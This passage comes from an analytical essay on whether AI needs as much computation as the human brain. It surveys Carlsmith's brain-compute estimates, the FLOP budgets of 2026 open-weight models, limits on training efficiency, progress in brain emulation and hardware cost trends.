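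Passing the floor removes one reason to think AGI can't come soon, but it doesn't supply the software. At the current scale, compute alone is also a poor guide to which model is best. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 set a new standard with less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

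The absence of human-level AI in 2022 is evidence against the view that 10^24 FLOP would be enough with the methods of the time, but not against a floor of 10^24 FLOP. It also doesn't refute Byrnes's ceiling, which assumes an algorithm that nobody has found.

Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10^28 FLOP is still 20 times Grok 4's total training compute. Someone could therefore accept that AI has passed the brain's figure and still think that today's methods need more compute than anyone has used. But the argument for that higher floor has to rest on how inefficiently current systems learn, because the brain's computation accounts for only 10^24 FLOP.

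## Does AI need as much computation as the brain?

A brain-based floor fails if AI can do the brain's work with much less computation than the brain uses, so it depends on how small e can be in the formula e × B × T. Carlsmith, whose figures for the brain appear throughout this debate, didn't try to determine that. He compares his project to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river when the only evidence is an existing bridge. Counting its bricks could show that 100,000 are enough, but whether 50,000 would do depends on the limits of bridge-building, and one bridge is very little evidence about those.

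His conclusions are one-sided in the same way, because he gives amounts that would probably be enough but none that he thinks would be too little. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

### What would make the brain's computation a minimum

A mathematical proof would be the best support for a floor on the computation AI needs. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that no program could do a job in fewer than a certain number of steps. For example, any program that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs at least about n × log n comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has a proof like this for human-level thinking, and it is hard to see how one would start. It would need an exact definition of the task, which is hard to give for something like reviewing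 a paper for the journal *Nature*, one of Carlsmith's examples of what brains can do. Such proofs also tend to describe how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so they probably wouldn't provide a figure in FLOP.

Evidence that evolution had already found the most efficient design could also support a minimum compute requirement for AI. Christiano told Carlsmith that he expected evolution to have come close for at least some tasks, and that these tasks would use most of the brain's resources. If so, a machine that had to do everything a brain does would need about as much computation as a brain. Carlsmith didn't investigate this claim. It is plausible for the evolutionarily old skills that Erdil discusses, such as vision and movement, but a machine could do a lot of science and programming without them.

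The evidence for a minimum is mostly a record of failure. For decades, programs that ran on far less than 10^15 FLOP/s could not see, hold a conversation or write useful software. If AI kept failing below some amount of computation and succeeded only above it, that would be good evidence for a minimum, even without a theory to explain it. But another obvious explanation for the failures is that nobody had found the right software. Carlsmith distinguishes the computation a task needs in principle from the computation it needs given what training and engineering could find. A minimum for the next few years only has to hold in the second, practical sense, so a long record of failure would count for a lot if it had continued.

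### The computation a 2026 model uses

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so outsiders know how big they are. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a piece of text that averages a little less than an English word. Each active parameter costs about 2 FLOP per token, one multiplication and one addition. At 50 tokens a second, the model therefore uses:

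**2 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 50 = 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s**

That is about 200 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. The same calculation works for other open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which is larger, and V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek, 2026).

| Model | Active parameters | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | Shortfall from 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 1.0 × 10^13 | about 100 times |
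| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 4.9 × 10^12 | about 200 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 16 billion when writing | 1.6 × 10^12 | about 600 times |

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash beats V4-Pro on benchmarks. Franzen (2026), writing for the technology site VentureBeat, found that early outside evidence pointed more to better value for money than to a clear lead in ability. Even if V4.1-Flash only matched V4-Pro, DeepSeek would have cut the computation per generated token by two thirds within the year.

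The size of the shortfall depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's range, V4-Pro would use half as much computation as a brain, and the comparison would show very little about whether AI needs as much computation as the brain.

The sum also leaves out attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier text as it writes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that attention accounts for the largest share of computation when the text is extremely long. DeepSeek redesigned attention so that, with a million tokens of earlier text, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as the older V3.2. V4-Pro would reach 10^15 FLOP/s only if attention made each token require 200 times as much computation.

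Running many copies of a model at once makes it easier to reach the brain's level of computation. Two hundred copies of V4-Pro, each generating 50 tokens a second, together use about as much computation as one brain.

The biggest omission is training, which takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token because the computer has to work out how to adjust each parameter as well as use it. V4-Pro's initial training covered 33 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.3 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. Later training and failed experiments add to this total. V4-Pro runs on far less computation than a brain, but training it took at least ten times the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs while growing up.

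Running a model with V4-Pro's abilities therefore does not require 10^15 FLOP/s. Training one does not require 10^26 FLOP either, unless the later stages of V4-Pro's training used ten times as much computation as the initial stage. Training could still require at least 10^24 FLOP, because V4-Pro used more than that.

### What AI did with this much computation

The developers of the most capable models don't publish how large those models are, but open models are only months behind. *DeepSeek-V4* puts V4-Pro three to six months behind the leaders in reasoning. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can finish, with closed models handling software tasks of 8 to 12 hours. Because the lag is so short, the open models' published sizes are a fair guide to the running computation that such tasks need.

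For one large piece of mathematics, it is possible to estimate a total. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) announced a version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof that a computer can check line by line. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been leading a community effort to write one since 2024. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that dozens of AI agents, working with a researcher, took 11 days and produced roughly 6 billion tokens. If the model has 10^11 active parameters, about as many as Kimi K3, writing those tokens took:

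**2 × 10^11 × 6 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP**

A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take two weeks to do the computation the whole team did in 11 days, so the team averaged roughly the rate of one brain.

That figure could easily be too low, since Anthropic's model may be much larger than assumed, and the sum leaves out the computation needed for attention and for the text the agents read. If the true total were a hundred times higher, it would equal about four years of one brain's activity, or roughly what the brains of two mathematicians working since 2024 would have used.

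Anthropic then repeated the job with 1,000 agents and no researcher directing them. The agents finished in 28.7 hours and wrote a third as many tokens as in the first run, though they started with an outline and 47 results from it. Carlsmith's point about bridges applies here too, because the first run used enough tokens to do the job but more than a later run needed.

Discovering a proof is harder than turning a known one into code. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Compared with coding a known proof, this result is much better evidence of what AI can do, but worse evidence of how little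 computation it needs. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis...* (Grey Enlightenment, 2026) points out that Alpöge didn't disclose how much computing power was used, and argues that it was central to the result. The proof may have used as much computing power as many brains.

AI still trails people at a lot of ordinary work. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether the maintainers of open-source software would accept a model's code. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the leading models, scored 49.1%, according to *Anthropic发布Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). On the Remote Labor Index, which measures how many real remote-work tasks a model can complete by itself, Fable 5.2 improved from a starting point of just 17.9%. AI can also explain itself poorly. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the proof,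 as Alpöge first released it, ran to the equivalent of 60,000 pages, and that mathematicians were struggling to follow it.

Someone defending a floor could say that 10^12 or 10^13 FLOP/s is too little for these tasks. Model size does seem to matter for some abilities. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the smaller V4-Flash has less knowledge than V4-Pro and does worse on the most complex agent tasks, although it does about as well at reasoning when given more time.

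But recent improvements don't seem to have required much more computation per token. Fable 5.2 scored higher on FrontierCode than Fable 5.1, which scored 32.4%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable 5.2 also writes up to 30% faster and costs less. Speed and price are only indirect signs of computation, since better chips or lower profit margins could also explain the changes. Still, if Fable 5.1 had been failing tasks because it was too small, a model that did better should have had to be larger.

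This evidence doesn't refute a minimum compute requirement for AI that can do everything people can, because no such AI exists. But AI's record of failure no longer includes advanced mathematics or a day's programming, which were once natural examples of work that needed a brain.

### How far training could improve

The argument that AI needs at least as much computation as the brain is stronger for training, where today's systems are plainly less efficient than people. The essay *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* considers the possibility that AI needs more than 2,500 times as much data or experience as a person to learn the same skills, and argues that developers can't simply supply that much. It cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He calculates that developers have already scaled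 this up so far that scaling it up by the same factor again would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

That is a serious objection to continuing with current methods, but it assumes that AI will keep learning as inefficiently as it does now. In an article, the research organisation Forethought examined the related worry that AI would need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought accepts that current algorithms need a lot of data, but doubts that a shortage of data would stop AI progress from accelerating.

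An earlier Forethought paper, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), estimates how much more efficient AI training could become. It compares 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning with 10^29 FLOP for training a future model. If each FLOP were as useful to the model as to a person, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than the person, a gap that better software could in principle close.

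Davidson and his colleagues think the limits of human learning and the brain's design leave room for another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude of improvement, for a total of 9 to 17. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of their learning material is poor. The brain also gets very little training for its size. Its algorithms have to work within biological constraints, and evolution found them by blind search. People differ a lot in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is not the best possible design.

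If the extra 4 to 12 orders of magnitude applied directly to human-level AI, e could eventually fall to between a ten-thousandth and a trillionth. At the bottom of that range, training would take 10^12 FLOP, which the V100 processor Carlsmith cites could perform in a hundredth of a second. Because that is very hard to believe, it is more sensible to read the estimate as describing how much more useful a large amount of computation could become, which doesn't imply that a tiny amount could produce a human-level mind.

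The paper is a rough research note, and the 4 to 12 estimate is a judgment about several factors that nobody has measured. But it gives good reasons to doubt that the brain is optimal, and Yudkowsky's arguments about the brain's slow, noisy parts support that doubt. These arguments concern what is eventually possible, and the paper gives no dates.

### How much a doubtful premise can exclude

A reader who is unsure whether AI needs as much computation as the brain can still use a floor, but has to discount it. Suppose the reader gives AI by some date a 30% chance before considering the floor. The floor would exclude that date if its premise held, and the reader thinks the premise is 60% likely. If the premise is true, the chance of AI by then is zero. If it is false, and the 30% still applies, the overall chance is:

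**0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 30% = 12%**

The floor cuts the chance by more than half, to one in eight, which is still far from impossible. The table shows the result for other starting points.

| Confidence in the premise | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 24% | 48% |
| 60% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| 90% | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

If ruling out early AI means putting its chance below 1%, a reader who starts at 30% has to be about 97% sure of the premise. A reader who starts at 10%, and so already thinks early AI is unlikely, has to be more than 90% sure.

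The starting figure has to be estimated without considering the floor. If a reader chose 30% partly because the brain seemed hard to match, they would be counting the same doubt twice, and the 12% would be too low. The 12% could also be too high, because a premise can be false by a small margin. If AI needed half as much computation as the floor claims, the earliest date would be only slightly earlier, and most of the excluded period would stay excluded.

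A record of failures mixed with successes in mathematics and programming can't justify 97% confidence, though a hardness proof could. The premise must also be strong enough to exclude the date in question. Developers have already used more than 10^24 FLOP in training, so a reader could be certain that training advanced AI takes at least that much without ruling out its arrival next year.

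## How much computation the brain performs

A floor of the form e × B × T also depends on B, the brain's rate of computation. Byrnes puts it at no more than 10^14 FLOP/s, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10^20 FLOP/s or more. Most of this gap, which is at least a millionfold, comes from different judgments about how much of the activity inside a neuron a computer would have to reproduce, rather than from measurement error.

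Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of the project, he gives the most weight to the "mechanistic method", which adds up the work of the brain's parts.

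### Counting spikes

When a spike reaches a synapse, it releases chemicals that push the next neuron towards firing or away from it. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain is able to do only by changing the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduced the signals could ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The main cost is then:

**FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike**

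His low and high values give:

**10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s**

**10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s**

Older forecasts often assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, because spikes use a lot of energy. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie, based on the brain's energy supply, that neurons in the cortex average only 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body does. Recordings tend to show higher rates, but electrodes may mostly pick up the most active cells. Assuming 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead of 200 lowers Kurzweil's estimate from 2 × 10^16 calculations a second to between 10^13 and 10^14.

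The case for one FLOP per spike is that a spike either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, it changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that by adding one number. The number needn't be precise, since most estimates of the information in a synapse's strength are around five bits or fewer. The high figure of 100 FLOP per spike allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's response rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Sarpeshkar's 2010 estimate includes 40 FLOP for that response.

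The neuron then combines its inputs and either fires or stays silent. Simulating this step could take about as much computation as simulating the synapses, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, because a simulation may have to update every neuron each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived.

| Model of the neuron | Time between updates | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
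|---|---|---|---|
| The simple rule used in artificial networks | 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 1 millisecond | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, which tracks electric currents through the cell's membrane | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary. His impression is that many computational neuroscientists who have a view would agree.

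The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to adjust its synapses. In the simplest candidates, a synapse gets stronger or weaker according to the activity on either side of it, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. A more elaborate model gives each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, so that new learning doesn't wipe out old memories. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this takes 2 to 30 times as much computation as a model with one variable per synapse. Other changes, such as growing new synapses, are so rare that they should add little. He allows as much as 100 FLOP per spike for learning too.

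He doubts that the brain's other ways of signalling add much computation. Some chemical messengers spread slowly through whole groups of cells, and a neuron may fire several hundred times before it releases one packet of them. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as its neurons and probably help process information, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

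Carlsmith estimates a range of roughly 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for synapses, another for firing and a third for learning. The agreement among these ranges doesn't confirm them, because he started from one FLOP per spike and asked whether another factor of 10 to 100 would cover the complications. He says his low and high values are neither principled nor fully independent.

### Scaling up from the eye

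The "functional method" starts from a job that both a piece of the brain and a computer program can do. Moravec's retina estimate is the classic example. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and he treated each as reporting on one patch of the visual field. He allowed ten reports a second, because people can't tell separate images apart much faster than that. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

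**10^6 patches × 10 reports a second × 100 calculations = 10^9 calculations a second**

The brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses. The whole brain would then need between 10^12 and 10^15.

The retina also does things that Moravec left out. It anticipates where a moving object is going, responds when an expected flash fails to appear, and adjusts to enormous changes in brightness. More recent estimates come from artificial networks trained to predict the spikes of individual retinal cells. Carlsmith calculates that one network trained on salamander cells needs about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, and another trained on primate cells needs about 10^8. A million cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

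These figures for the retina are 10,000 to 100,000 times higher than Moravec's. The functions he missed may explain some of the difference, but Carlsmith would be surprised if they explained all of it. Moravec estimated the compute needed to detect edges and movement, whereas the networks have to reproduce what each cell does, whether or not it is useful. Nobody has shown that the networks need to be so large. Even at their current size, they are incomplete models of the retina, as the salamander network handles only small black-and-white images.

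Carlsmith also tries the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, needs about 10^9 FLOP per picture, so recognising ten pictures a second, as people can, takes 10^10 FLOP/s. He then has to guess what share of the brain does the same job and how far the classifier falls short of a person. His middle guesses are 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain and a factor of 100:

**10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s**

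**10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.0001 = 10^16 FLOP/s**

Other guesses he considers give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. He admits that the question may not make sense, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He takes the result as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

### What 20 watts allows

The "limit method" looks for a cap on the brain's computation in its energy supply. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. Erasing a bit turns two possible states of a machine into one, which makes the machine more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow total disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered, and heat is what does it. At body temperature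 the minimum is:

**1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit**

The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, therefore allow:

**20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second**

We can convert erasures into FLOP/s by counting the bits each operation erases. A computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer starts with 16 bits and ends with 8, so it erases at least 8. If each multiplication erases only 8 bits, 20 watts could power at most about 10^21 multiplications a second. Efficient designs for today's multiplier circuits erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19.

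This is not a strict cap on the brain, which may not do anything resembling a FLOP. In principle, a machine can also avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. But most of what biologists know about the brain suggests that it is far less energy-efficient than such a machine. Carlsmith notes that a typical spike in the cortex uses 10 to 100 billion kT, and one physicist he consulted described it as passing on a single bit. Cells get their energy from ATP molecules, which release about 25 kT each, so the brain's 20 watts corresponds to roughly 2 × 10^20 molecules a second. Christiano was very confident that the brain would need at least ten ATP molecules to do anything as useful as a FLOP. That would limit it to about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a fifth of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lowest figure.

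Carlsmith's last approach, the "communication method", compares how fast brains and computers move data. By Christiano's rough figures, a V100 processor moves data at least ten times as fast as a brain does. If the balance between communication and calculation is similar in both, the brain computes no faster than the V100, at 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts instead multiplied the number of spikes crossing synapses by the ratio of calculation to communication measured in eight supercomputers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17, at least 100 times more. Christiano's comparison also changes if it includes memory, because a V100 may have thousands of times less than a brain. Carlsmith hasn't checked either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

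Overall, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is under 10%. This allows for a chance of almost one in two that the requirement is above 10^15. But he finds the arguments for a requirement below his main range more convincing than the arguments for one above it.

### How much detail to copy

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that estimates the cost of simulating a human brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith reports their figures for these five levels:

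| Level of detail | What the simulation follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | The overall activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | The spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Metabolome | The cell's small molecules and their reactions | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | The condition of the cell's molecular machinery | 10^27 |
| Stochastic behaviour of single molecules | The random movements of each molecule | 10^43 |

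Estimates of the number of synapses differ by a factor of about ten, and so do the firing rates that Carlsmith considers plausible. But the estimates for the levels in the table differ by 28 orders of magnitude. Henry Markram, who founded the Blue Brain Project to simulate a rodent's brain, has given figures of both 10^18 for a very detailed simulation of a human brain and 4 × 10^29 for one that tracks its molecules.

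Small modelling decisions can also outweigh the measurements. Carlsmith's lowest estimate for synapses counts a FLOP only when a spike arrives. If a simulation instead updated every synapse each millisecond, the cost at one FLOP per update would be 10^17 to 10^18, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times more for the same synapses firing at the same rate. That choice explains most of the difference between his figures and the roadmap's spiking network. (By the method used elsewhere in the roadmap, Carlsmith points out, that entry looks too low. The arithmetic gives 10^19.)

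In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie between the spiking network and the metabolome. The compute required at those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude, so the range was wide even among people interested enough in emulation to attend.

The higher figures describe how much computation it would take to copy a brain, which can be far more than the brain itself performs, as with Byrnes's simulated pocket calculator. Carlsmith works out how large the error could be for a V100 GPU. If neuroscientists found one, didn't know how it worked, and counted one FLOP per clock tick for each of its 2 × 10^10 transistors, at 10^9 ticks a second, they would estimate that it performs 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what it can do. Nobody knows whether a synapse is more like a transistor or a whole multiplier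 circuit, so we can't tell how much to correct estimates for the brain. Estimates can also be too low if they rely on a model that uses little computation but leaves out something essential and doesn't work at all.

Emulating a particular person is more demanding than matching a person's abilities, which is all AI has to do. The copy has to preserve that person's memories and habits, which may depend on the exact state of trillions of synapses. Kurzweil thought about 10^16 calculations a second would be enough to match the brain's functions, but allowed up to 10^19 for simulating an individual personality, with 1,000 calculations for every spike at a synapse.

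Some direct evidence comes from crustaceans, whose stomachs contain a circuit of about 30 neurons that produces rhythmic muscle movements. Researchers simulated over 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce much the same rhythm. A program would need a particular crab's settings only to emulate that crab, since any working combination would keep a stomach moving. Carlsmith suspects that a program could generate the rhythm directly, without simulating neurons, although Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that most models fail to capture how smoothly the real one changes from one mode to another.

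### One neuron as a deep network

The best-known evidence for a high estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 preprint Carlsmith discusses. They used an existing, very detailed computer model of a large neuron from the cortex rather than recording from a living one. They fed random patterns of spikes into the model's synapses and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond.

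The successful network had seven layers of 128 channels each, or 896 in all, which is presumably the source of the 1,000 artificial neurons that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite. It explained 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.99 on a standard measure of how well it distinguished moments with a spike from moments without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could reproduce the model's output, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

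The seven-layer network performs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, for every millisecond it simulates. That is 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and for the whole brain:

**2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s**

Carlsmith takes the result seriously but doesn't give it much weight by itself. The researchers expect somebody to find a smaller network that works, and they have published their data so that others can look for one. Their network had to predict exact voltages, which may be more precision than the rest of the brain needs. It also ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed model it imitated. Simulating every neuron with the detailed model would take roughly 10^24 FLOP/s, so the researchers had already cut the computation by three orders of magnitude while keeping nearly all of the behaviour. Their first attempt is unlikely to have found all the possible reductions.

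In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues fitted a much smaller, two-layer network to a detailed model of a cortical neuron and explained 94% of the variation in its output, compared with 82% for a single layer. The two studies used different neuron models and inputs, so this result doesn't refute the later one, but it does suggest that the size of network needed depends a lot on what the network has to predict.

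Part of the dispute is about dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, so each branch might act as a small processor. Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy on Carlsmith's project and now runs Anthropic, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation this adds. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying a single 10-FLOP firing rule takes 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches that each add up 100 inputs and apply their own 10-FLOP rule before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises roughly elevenfold.

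This reply works best for simulations that already update every input at every time step. Carlsmith calculates that if a simulation computes only when spikes arrive, but has to check every dendritic branch each millisecond, a hundred or a thousand branches per neuron could raise the total computation a hundredfold or more. He thinks dendrites are probably the biggest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires.

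### Why working emulations are still missing

A complete emulation of even a small brain would help settle how much detail matters, because researchers could simplify it step by step until it stopped behaving like the animal. Nobody has one that would allow this test. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the main obstacle is a shortage of experimental data, more than hardware or algorithms. No one has yet recorded the activity of every neuron in any animal's brain.

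The report considers faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, plausible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. If the compute needed for a simulation is proportional to the number of neurons, a fly would need 10^11 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range, or a thousandth of a V100. With a network like Beniaguev's for each neuron, it would need 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 20 V100s. The simulation would be beyond the Fugaku supercomputer only at the level of the metabolome, where it would need 10^19 FLOP/s. A laboratory with good enough data on flies could therefore run and compare simulations at the levels that people mostly argue about.

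Larger brains are much harder to map. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on tracing all the connections among a mouse's 70 million neurons. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Having people check the computer's tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

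Even where computers limit brain simulations, the constraint may be memory rather than FLOP/s. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose synapse strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have enough memory to store them, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, according to Carlsmith.

AI development doesn't depend on brain emulation, since modern AI systems are fundamentally different from brain emulations, as *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* points out.

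### What would raise or lower the estimate

Better counts of synapses or spikes could change the estimate by perhaps a factor of ten, but discoveries about what neurons do with their spikes could change it much more.

Beniaguev and colleagues have proposed an experiment that could raise the estimate. If one cortical neuron is equivalent to a seven-layer network, it should be possible to teach a living neuron a task that such a network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano is very sceptical that this would work. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than the simple models allow. The estimate would also rise if synapses turned out to do important computation between spikes, or if learning in the brain depended on complicated chemistry that simple rules can't replace.

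The most promising way to reach a lower figure is to model groups of neurons instead of individual ones. Neurons are noisy, and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing. One study suggests that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions. If ten numbers capture that activity, a program might need far less than one FLOP per spike. Carlsmith writes that he would investigate this first if he had more time. A smaller artificial network that matched Beniaguev's neuron model equally well would also weaken the main evidence for very high figures.

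A higher B wouldn't necessarily mean a higher compute floor. DeepSeek's V4-Pro writes software on about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and would still do so if neuroscientists proved that the brain performs 10^21. For that kind of work, e would be smaller than people had thought, and e × B would stay the same. The discovery would raise the floor only for abilities that AI still lacks, and only if those abilities depend on the newly found complexity and engineers can't get the same result with less computation. In locusts, for instance, a neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions appears to use intricate electrical processes to take logarithms and multiply, which a computer can do in a handful of operations.

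## How efficient computer hardware is

People who agree that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, and that AI needs that much computing power, could still give dates fifteen years apart for when computers reach that level, depending on which of four measures of hardware they use.

| Measure | What reaching 10^15 FLOP/s means | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rated FLOP/s | One chip can do it, according to its data sheet | 2023 |
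| Achieved FLOP/s | One chip does it on real work | Late 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | $1,000 buys it | About 2032 |
| FLOP per joule | A chip does it on the brain's 20 watts | About 2038 |

Nvidia's H100, on sale by early 2023, is rated at 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Real workloads run slower than that, and *Architecture, Simulation and Software Stack to Support Post-CMOS Accelerators* (2025) notes that AI training sometimes uses less than half of the available speed. The GB200, which buyers began to receive in late 2024, is rated at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it exceeds 10^15 even at half speed.

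The later dates assume that current trends continue. An H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the newer GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar after adjusting for numerical precision. The equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore costs about $11,000. Performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and at that rate the price would fall to $1,000, Kurzweil's budget, in about six years. Matching the brain on 20 watts would require about 50 times the energy efficiency of 2026 hardware. That would take nearly twelve years if efficiency improves by 40% a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

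Even a single measure can give very different answers. Dividing FLOP/s by FLOP per joule gives the power a computer needs, in watts. Here are two estimates for the same brain, both using hardware from around 2020:

**10^15 ÷ (5 × 10^9) = 200,000 watts**

**10^15 ÷ (2.5 × 10^12) = 400 watts**

The first efficiency comes from a list of supercomputers and the second from the data sheet of Nvidia's A100 chip. Supercomputer rankings are based on tests of whole machines using 64-bit numbers, whereas the A100 figure is for one chip using 16-bit numbers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, expect the energy per operation to grow with the square of the number of bits. By that rule, going from 64 bits to 16 accounts for a factor of 16 in the 500-fold difference. The data sheet also counts multiplications by zero that the A100 skips, which accounts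 for another factor of two. Without those, the A100's rating is about 1.25 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, slightly below the H100's 1.4 × 10^12.

The A100 figure is the better guide for AI because neural networks tolerate low precision. But it is a rated figure, and a brain-sized network may achieve much less in practice.

### Power and price in 2026

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) assumes that AI hardware in 2026 sustains 10^12 FLOP per joule. Nvidia's newer R200 chip draws roughly twice as much power as the B200 before it, and doesn't always perform more FLOP per joule.

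The table uses that efficiency, electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, and two rental prices from late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for an H100, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for a B200. The B200 is rated at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

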